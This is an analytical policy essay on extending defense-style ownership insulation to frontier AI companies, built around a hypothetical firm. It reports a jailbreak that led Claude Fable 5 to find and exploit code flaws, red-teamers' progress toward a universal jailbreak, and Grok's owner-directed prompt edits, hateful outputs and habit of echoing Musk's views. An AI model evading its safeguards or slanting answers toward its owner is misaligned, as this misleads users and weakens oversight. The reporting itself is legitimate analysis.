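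Anthropic writes that the government cited "national security authorities" but gave no specifics about its concern, and the company's statement doesn't name the statute. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours* (2026) relays a Fortune interview with a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

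#### What had Amazon found?

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), a jailbreak found by Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. The government's public account gave little detail about the original danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

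Anthropic's account is more detailed, though Anthropic also has the most to lose. On June 12 it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It also reported that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that's right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little.

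But officials had other grounds for concern. SiliconANGLE also quotes Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards at the UK government's AI security institute. Davies wrote on June 9 that his team needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, and that after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Davies's post is consistent with Anthropic's reply that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's claim that every jailbreak disclosed to it was benign or minor. SiliconANGLE couldn't tell whether the British findings influenced the directive.

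#### Does using a chatbot count as an export?

The legal theory behind the directive is open to doubt. The main US export rules for commercial technology cover sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A foreign user of Fable 5 receives its output, while the weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009 onward, the Commerce Department treated letting foreigners use computing capacity over the internet as a service, not as an export of the software that ran there. Members of Congress have introduced a Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

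The government would have a stronger case for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might see source code or handle the model weights. It could also argue that a model's answer is sometimes a controlled technology, for example if it explains how to build a guidance system. That would support restrictions on certain answers or customers, but extending them to every foreign user is a stretch. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, and the government withdrew it so quickly that no court seems to have ruled on the question.

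On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It then lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often. It published its commitments on early access and testing in the same announcement.

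The letter is the fastest and most forceful of the four triggers. It requires no contract, published threshold or prior cooperation from the company. It can apply to any developer the government names, but a developer that isn't named can carry on even if its model is just as easy to jailbreak. The letter also restricts only access. Under a similar letter, Pellham's Canadian director couldn't use the company's best model but could still vote on whether to train its successor. The American founder would keep both access and power but lose a great deal of revenue. Officials would have separated a foreigner from the technology, which is half of what a FOCI agreement does, but left the foreigner's control of the company intact.

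Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. A legislature creating such a process would have to decide in advance which companies it covered.

### A size threshold

Insulation rules could apply to companies above set thresholds for training compute and revenue, as AI safety laws in California and New York do. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds.

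New York requires every frontier model developer to publish reports about its models and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. California's requirements are broadly similar.

A threshold based on the computing power used in training is attractive because it's simple. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the total against the company's records without testing the model for dangerous abilities. Nobody needs a security clearance to know what the threshold is. This approach relies on the assumption that the most capable models will also be the ones that took the most computing power to train.

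A disclosure on December 4, 2026 seriously weakened that assumption. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the disclosure as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

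Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. backslashN reports a clarification on X that Kaplan's figures include both stages, so they don't omit reinforcement learning that could push the totals above the threshold. California's law also counts both stages, so the figures can be compared directly with its threshold, and those models fall outside the definition.

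The two laws may still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that a statement about most Claude models is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more than 10^26. One such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. Ownership rules would apply to the company as a whole, so it wouldn't much matter which model had crossed the threshold.

The protection this gives the threshold is probably temporary. Nesov guesses, as an outsider, that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. A developer with the new methods would need

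3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations

to match it. The laws cover only models that used more than 10^26, so this developer would land exactly on the line and fall outside. After another threefold improvement, it would need only about 3.3 × 10^25. Nesov's inputs could easily be off by a factor of two, but this would change when the threshold stops catching models like Fable 5, not whether it does.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. A recent proposal would set a safety threshold at 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could burden smaller developers and give better-funded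 laboratories an edge. He said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure makes the gap look much smaller, since models just under 10^26 are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Still, the objection has some force, because a lower threshold would cover more companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and ownership insulation would burden a small company far more than a safety report would.

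Kaplan prefers to measure what finished models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models scored almost the same on the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, so the improvement did not come from the first stage. Anthropic proposes to combine tests of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This would track danger better than an operation count, but it would lose the simplicity that made the count attractive, and companies and regulators would argue about the results.

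The revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to whether one person has too much control. A laboratory with $5 billion from a single backer and no sales would fall below the $500 million threshold, although few companies could be more dependent on one person. The affiliate rule helps only if the backer also controls a large business, because it adds that business's revenue to the laboratory's but doesn't count the backer's personal wealth.

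The affiliate rule is also the only part of these thresholds that depends on control. Affiliates are companies that control one another or share a controller, so the state has to trace who controls whom to add up their revenue. The total determines which developers must provide safety documents. New York may learn something about a developer's owners through registration, but neither law limits the owners' votes, board seats or access to the models.

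Suppose Pellham earned $2 billion last year and trained its best model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Neither law would treat it as a frontier developer, despite its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that already meet the computing test. If its next model used 2 × 10^26 operations, Pellham would have to register and publish a safety framework, but its founder could then rewrite that framework.

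### Combining a trigger with an ownership rule

The rules triggered by powerful models don't restrict owners, and the contract rule restricts them only when the government buys something. Congress could combine the two, for example by requiring any company with a covered frontier model to disclose its owners and negotiate a mitigation agreement, whether or not it sold anything to the government. The agencies couldn't impose these requirements by building on the June order, which disclaims even much milder mandatory requirements. A new statute would also have to replace the word "foreign" in the FOCI test to affect someone like Pellham's founder.

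| Trigger | What starts it | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | Does it reach ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract (proposed) | A contract or subcontract above $5 million | Sellers of custom work; commercial sellers if an official overrides the exemption | Most sellers of standard subscriptions; companies that don't sell to the Pentagon | Yes, but only foreign ownership |
| Capability finding | Designation by the NSA director under a classified cyber test | Developers of models with strong hacking skills | Models dangerous in other ways; perhaps models nobody submits | No |
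| Export-control letter | A government directive to a named company | Any developer the government chooses | Every developer it doesn't name | No; it cuts off foreigners' access but leaves their votes |
| Size threshold | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with at least one very large training run | Efficient developers; for the extra duties, rich laboratories with few sales | No; it counts affiliates' revenue but doesn't limit owners |

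## Can the sensitive part be fenced off when the model is the product?

If Congress combined a capability trigger with an ownership rule and Pellham AI had to negotiate a mitigation agreement, the lawyers would have to decide what belongs inside the perimeter. This was fairly easy at Calder Radar, but it may be the hardest part of Pellham's negotiation because the model that needs protecting is also the product the company sells to everybody.

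The government can isolate its own copy of a model, and a company can restrict access to its weights. But the owner can still shape the model from which the government's copy is made. Restrictions broad enough to prevent this would cover most of the company.

### Why a defense perimeter can be small

Say Calder has 250 employees, and 40 of them work on the part of the new radar that uses Top Secret data about enemy aircraft. They work on one floor of one building, on a network with no connection to Calder's ordinary email, and the security officer keeps a list of their names. The other 210 people design antennas, service older radars or run the payroll, and can do their jobs without the secret data.

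Sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, are rooms for especially sensitive intelligence work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks and a ban on personal electronics, including fitness trackers. Few people can enter more than one working area. These measures are slow and expensive, but tolerable if they apply to one floor of a building.

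Calder's proxy holders run the whole company, so their authority reaches well beyond that floor. But they have no authority outside Calder, and Nordhav still manages its Swedish factories as it likes. If the radars had been one product line within a larger American firm, the owner might have followed Brower and Capito's advice and moved them into a subsidiary. A defense company can therefore confine both its secrets and the restrictions on its owner's power to limited parts of the business.

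### An AI developer, asset by asset

Pellham has six assets that somebody might want to protect from its owner.

| Asset | Do consumer, business and government work share it? | What a separate government version would take |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes; a custom version usually starts from the same weights | A copy of the file, perhaps with fine-tuning |
| Training methods | Yes | A second research group |
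| Training data | Mostly; an agency can add its own data during fine-tuning | A separate store for the agency's data, with the rest still in common |
| Instructions given to the deployed model | Often not; each product can have its own | A different page of text |
| Computing clusters | Yes for training; not necessarily for running the model | Government machines to run the model, or a second huge cluster to train one |
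| Release decisions | Yes for the general model | An agency's own decision about when to install an update |

The Pentagon buys from companies that also serve the public. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On August 31, 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The OpenAI product went through months of security testing and is approved only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Frontier training runs are so expensive that a developer has a strong reason to sell the result to everyone, though a shared brand name doesn't prove that the weights are identical.

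Training methods are even harder to divide. If a Pellham researcher finds a better way to teach the model to plan ahead, the improvement helps it plan both holiday itineraries and supply convoys. Training data is similarly hard to divide, except that an agency can keep its documents on its own network and use them only for fine-tuning.

The instructions are the easiest asset to separate. A developer usually gives its deployed model a system prompt, a text that the model processes along with each user's request, and can write a different one for each customer. Customers ask for different behaviour, too. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. (Making a model refuse less may take fine-tuning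 as well as new instructions.)

Existing government security mostly protects the place where the model runs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that federal agencies use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services. A developer can therefore serve the government without applying the full set of security controls to its own development environment, where people make nearly all the decisions about what the model will be like.

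### How one programme becomes the whole company

Suppose Pellham has $2 billion in annual revenue, of which $30 million, or 1.5%, comes from the Pentagon for a convoy-planning model. The government wants to keep Pellham's founder from influencing the model, so its lawyers start with the 15 people who fine-tune it and then look at who else can affect it.

1. The convoy model is Pellham's general model with some extra training. If the perimeter covers only the 15 fine-tuners, the founder can still change the convoy model by changing the general one, so the general weights go inside.
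2. The weights are the result of the training data and methods. The teams that choose those go inside too.
3. Training occupies most of Pellham's largest cluster for months. Whoever allocates the computing time decides whether the next model exists, so the computing budget goes inside.
4. The convoy model can't get a major upgrade until the company finishes a new general model and decides that it is fit to use. Release decisions go inside.

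Sales, advertising and payroll stay outside the protected part of the company. The outside directors or proxy holders now set the research agenda, the product schedule and the largest item in the budget. An agreement meant to protect one programme has given them control of the firm, including the 98.5% of its business unrelated to the Pentagon.

Some proposals would draw a perimeter of about this size for other reasons. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) wants the government to treat high-risk models "and the methods to build them as state secrets", with cleared staff and government-audited data centers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that securing frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility that Washington shouldn't leave to the companies. Arnold is worried about Chinese spies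 and doesn't propose replacing anyone's shareholders. But if Congress made the methods secret and required a facility clearance to work on them, a FOCI review would follow and would cover the core of the company.

Pellham could instead create a subsidiary, Pellham Federal, with cleared staff and its own proxy holders. The subsidiary would license the general model and fine-tune it on a classified network. This would do a good job of keeping the military's convoy data away from the founder. But Pellham Federal couldn't make its own frontier model on $30 million a year, so it would have to take whatever the parent company trained next.

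### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented example of influence through a shared model is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. In 2025, changes to a few lines of Grok's system prompt repeatedly altered what it told the public. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing the prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

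Early in the year, Grok's answers listed Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, and then the answers softened. According to The Decoder, xAI later admitted that someone had changed the prompt to shield the two men, and blamed unintentional actions by a team member who had come from OpenAI.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributes the change to an employee whom xAI didn't name and who had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing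 them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By early July, Grok's prompt included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

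xAI gave a narrower explanation for that day. Its apology, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot that was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the technical account that appeared under Grok's name. xAI's engineers had tested the instructions piece by piece and found three that caused the trouble. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend the politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like an engaging human. Together they led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

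To measure the larger drift, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under each of the prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. By July 11, the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so there are limits to what a prompt can do.

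xAI's statements blame the May change on someone acting without permission and the July 8 episode on a mistake. Neither establishes that Musk ordered anything. The June complaint is better evidence of an owner's influence, because the prompt then changed in the direction Musk wanted, though this is still circumstantial. For designing a perimeter, it may not matter much who was responsible. If one employee could change the public product before dawn, the person who runs the company could do it during office hours, and the checks xAI promised in May wouldn't help. Those checks stop employees from skipping review. A controller can tell the reviewers to approve.

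Perhaps none of this would have reached a government user. The Times found that a version for businesses, called "Unprompted Grok", ran without the political instructions and answered much more neutrally. A Pentagon deployment with its own prompt would presumably have avoided the July 8 episode as well.

However, another problem that xAI disclosed that July didn't come from a written instruction. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align its answer with the company's. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the fix, a new line in the prompt requiring independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The tendency probably came from training. If so, it was in the weights, and anyone who ran the same weights without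 the new line could have had the same problem. On a classified network the model couldn't have searched Musk's posts, but it might still have guessed at his views.

### Protecting secrets and protecting behaviour

A perimeter could keep the owner from learning the company's secrets, or from changing what the product does. Mitigation agreements were written mainly for the first purpose. The technology and communications plans, for example, regulate what the company passes to the owner.

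The agreements partly address the second purpose, since a proxy agreement stops the owner from directing the business. But sabotage through ownership was never the most likely problem with a radar. Nordhav could make Calder's radar ignore a certain aircraft only if American engineers built it wrong, and the Air Force could check by flying that aircraft past the radar. A language model has no specification that would allow a similar check. The Times learned a lot from its 41 questions, but a model that answers all of them fairly could still favor its owner on another question.

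Security engineers separate confidentiality (nobody steals the data) from integrity (nobody tampers with it). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants AI companies to protect every route to their weights against both theft and "unilateral modification", including by insiders. AI Frontiers cites the NSA as a precedent. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks.

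Pellham could adopt a similar rule for changes to its public model. Nobody, including the founder, could alter the deployed weights or the system prompt without approval from a second person whom the founder can't fire, and the company would record every change. The rule would cover a few decisions instead of whole departments, so it wouldn't give outsiders control of the company. It would probably have stopped the May 14 edit.

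It would help much less against slow influence. A founder who hires the research director, picks the training goals and rewards the teams that deliver can shape a model for a year without touching a controlled file. The second person would then receive a finished model and have to decide whether something was wrong with it.

### The people inside the fence

A defense perimeter generally admits only US citizens with clearances, but AI laboratories depend heavily on people who aren't eligible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a MacroPolo count in which 38% of researchers at top AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

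The 70% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, all of whom can apply for clearances. But the problem would be serious even at half that level. If Pellham's perimeter included 600 researchers and 35% of them were foreign nationals, the company would have to move 210 people off its main product.

Before the June 2026 export-control letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, administration officials had suggested barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. They dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected.

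The administration has also offered help. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting."

Just Security proposes to use that help to keep foreign researchers in their jobs. It would adapt the technology control plan, which semiconductor companies also use for export-controlled work. The screening would depend on what an employee could do:

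- Most staff would go through a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking skills, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and regular contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy the raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous monitoring afterwards.

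The laboratory would also log the prompts to its internal models and their outputs. Tracking who opened a restricted file, as an ordinary company can, would not be enough, because a model can produce restricted information that was never in a file.

Employees who are Chinese nationals would remain a hard case. They might need an export licence to work with certain technology, and US policy is to deny licences for weapons-related technical data. Just Security suggests keeping these employees away from specific weapons tests but otherwise letting them use the models.

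California law is another obstacle because it gives employees the right to request a copy of the report when their employer hires an outside firm to investigate them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it's about. The government could get around this by keeping the sensitive findings and sending the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state law for a small set of jobs.

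Mitch and colleagues consider two ways the government could do the vetting. It could extend ordinary clearances to AI researchers who have no federal contract, but only citizens would qualify. Or it could run selected background checks without granting a clearance, which could cover foreign nationals but would require new legal authority. DCSA would do much of the work in either case, and it already had a backlog of investigations in 2025. Mitch and colleagues also warn that incomplete or outdated databases could produce false positives.

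Graduated vetting looks like a good solution to the staffing problem, but it does very little about owners' influence over staff. Investigators look for foreign contacts, unexplained money and debts that someone could exploit. They have no reason to flag an American engineer whose job and $4 million in shares depend on staying on good terms with Pellham's founder.

### What a fence can still protect

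The case for defense-style insulation is strongest where the government runs its own copy of a model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. NNSA (2025), which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also announced this. OpenAI had said earlier that it would install the model with Microsoft's help and that researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

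This arrangement resembles Calder's secret floor. The scientists' questions stay on a government network. If OpenAI's chief executive ordered a change to ChatGPT's instructions, the copy on Venado would presumably behave as before until somebody installed a new one.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration of this kind, along with the first wide deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Being able to switch gives the Pentagon some protection against any single owner. But the replacement comes from a company with its own controllers, and each new version reflects whatever they decided during training. The fence at Los Alamos protects the government from changes made after installation, but the government has to rely on testing to catch changes made earlier.

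A company can also restrict access to the weights at a bearable cost. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), led by Sella Nevo, defines five security levels, from protection against hobby hackers to protection against the most capable spy agencies at Security Level 5. The strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most of the work in a laboratory doesn't require anyone to read the full weights directly, so the proposal is "very, very far" from putting a whole laboratory in a bunker, as critics imagine the top level would.

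An owner needs to read the weights even less than a researcher does. Pellham could forbid its founder, directors and investors from copying them, and nobody's work would suffer. This would reduce one of the worst risks of concentrated ownership, that the owner takes the model and runs it privately with the safeguards off. But the founder could still decide what the company trains and releases.

Full protection from foreign governments is much further off. In a 2025 essay, Nevo found that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models and also defend them against a determined, highly capable state. Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones, followed by government-owned data centers that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even if a model is kept at a very secure site, outsiders who can use it over the internet may be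 able to train a cheaper imitation on its answers.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven security regimes from other industries (their overview lists eight) to see what AI could borrow. These included the regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid, health records and payment cards. One was the National Industrial Security Program, the classified-contracting system to which the FOCI rules belong. They found no single best design and explicitly declined to offer any regime as a model to copy. They couldn't tell which ones produced the best security, because too little public data exists.

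Outside audits have shown that companies' own assurances aren't enough. When the health department began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Defense auditors who checked a sample of contractors in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and other gaps. A promise by Pellham that its founder stays out of the system prompt would deserve scepticism unless somebody outside the company could check the records.

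The study's options for AI range from voluntary cooperation to a federal law with inspections, fines and the power to halt training. All of them concern theft, tampering and misuse, and none would change who votes a company's shares. The classified programme isn't mandatory, as Mitch and colleagues point out, and Pellham would still have $1.97 billion a year from other customers without it.

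## Does the model survive the money and scale of a commercial AI company?

Pellham AI could give up its Pentagon contract with little effect on its business, so it has little reason to accept proxy holders in order to keep the contract, as Calder Radar does. Raising money under such limits may be easier than expected, since investors recently gave an AI company a record sum for shares with weak voting rights. But suppliers and lenders also have power over these companies, and the foreign ownership rules don't apply to the most important ones because they are American.

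### How much is a defense contract worth to an AI developer?

Anthropic's July 2025 award from the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole ceiling in twelve months, the award would have been worth

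$200 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.3%

of Anthropic's revenue. The company takes in that much about every 26 hours.

The award mattered more when the Pentagon made it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and the same calculation for that quarter gives 3.6%. The government's leverage fell by a factor of twelve in a year only because the company grew.

OpenAI received an award with the same ceiling. The Chinese commentator 小账本大生活 (2026), in *孙正义人生最后一场豪赌，OpenAI能让他再封神吗？*, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. At that rate, the ceiling is about 0.5% of a year's revenue.

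If a company earns the same profit margin on all its work, its owner should accept insulation only when the share of the business that depends on a clearance is larger than the share of the company's value that the limits would destroy. All of Calder's business depends on a clearance, so almost any limits are worth accepting. At Pellham the share is 1.5%, and if the proxy holders delayed everything the company sells by six days, the delay would cost about as much as the whole contract is worth.

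The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic, which provides a rough test of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter growth at about 45% and calls that disappointing by Anthropic's own standards. The break may have hurt Anthropic, but it didn't stop the company from growing quickly.

One award does understate what the government can offer. Other agencies buy AI too, defense contractors may avoid a supplier the Pentagon dislikes, and military spending on AI could grow a great deal. The government also has powers unrelated to buying, such as the export-control power behind the June letter. But using such a power to change a company's ownership would be compulsion, and the defense model depends on companies volunteering.

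### Large companies already work under these agreements

A defender of the model can reply that sizeable companies have operated under foreign ownership agreements for years. Leonardo DRS, the contractor with an Italian majority stockholder and a proxy agreement, had revenue of about $3.2 billion in 2024. It is also listed on a stock exchange, even though proxy holders vote the largest block of its shares.

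Leonardo DRS is more than 60 times the size of Calder, and the arrangement still seems workable there, which suggests the agreements don't only suit small firms. But Leonardo DRS earns most of its money from the US military, so it depends on its clearance much as Calder does. Anthropic, by contrast, takes in $3.2 billion in about 17 days, nearly all of it from customers who don't care whether it has a clearance.

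A better precedent would be a mostly commercial company that put its entire business under proxy holders to keep classified work worth 1% of its revenue. Companies in that position can more easily move the classified work into a separate subsidiary, though Pellham's subsidiary would still depend on a model that the founder controls.

### Will investors pay for shares with weak votes?

AI developers need far more outside money than defense contractors do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised another $81.3 billion the next month in the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

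Anthropic's obligations are larger still. The company disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and that excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Its cash in October and the proceeds of the share sale add up to about $212 billion, roughly a fifth of the combined total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more investors. 小账本大生活 reports an internal projection that OpenAI could spend as much as $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030.

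If investors refused to buy shares without normal voting power, ownership insulation could deprive an AI company of capital. Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence so far, because its shares carry unusually weak voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before offering shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
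|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

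Under this structure, a public investor has no say in choosing most of the board and always loses a general vote if the founders vote the other way. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, which makes them a little like proxy holders.

Some analysts expected this kind of structure to put investors off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a public purpose, could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but gave a range of 5.5 to 8.5, partly because it didn't yet know whether the founders would have control. But the shares opened 34% above their offer price of $83 and briefly valued Anthropic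 at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The opening price shows that any discount for weak voting rights was small enough for the company to accept, though the shares might have been worth even more with strong ones. A shareholder who can sell on Nasdaq on any weekday also needs a vote less than Nordhav does, since Nordhav would have to find a buyer for a whole radar company.

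But these investors gave up their votes to people they had chosen to back. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company and, with the employees' support, overrule the trust. Investors may well find government-approved proxy holders less attractive than a founder with a good record. The sale also provides little evidence about whether the founders would agree to lose their 50.1%.

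Shareholders would also get weaker compensation under a proxy agreement. Nordhav collected dividends from Calder, but Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay none. Its shareholders would therefore depend on the share price, which reflects research and spending decisions that someone else would make.

#### What a discount would cost Pellham

Suppose Pellham wants to raise $10 billion, and investors would value the existing company at $90 billion if its shares had ordinary votes. They would get 10% of the enlarged company. Now suppose a proxy agreement makes investors value Pellham at 10% less, or $81 billion. They would get

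$10 billion ÷ ($81 billion + $10 billion) ≈ 11%.

The existing owners give up one extra percentage point of the company. If Pellham raised money on these terms five times, the owners would end up with about 56% instead of 59%. That is annoying for them, but it doesn't stop Pellham from raising the money.

The same discount is much worse for the owners if the agreement is voluntary. Their shares fall from $90 billion to $81 billion, and in return Pellham keeps a contract with revenue of $30 million a year. A company is therefore very unlikely to volunteer for insulation to keep a defense contract. Investors could probably tolerate it if the law imposed it on every frontier developer, particularly if they knew the rules before they invested.

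### Suppliers and lenders have power without votes

Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic but have almost no votes. Anthropic's preliminary filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% of its stock after the sale and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting Class N shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If the main purpose of a proxy agreement is to separate ownership from votes, Anthropic has already largely achieved it for these two investors.

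The cloud companies that invest in Anthropic still have other ways to influence it. Anthropic trains and runs its models on their computers and reaches many of its customers through their online marketplaces, which bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest. Sales through these marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

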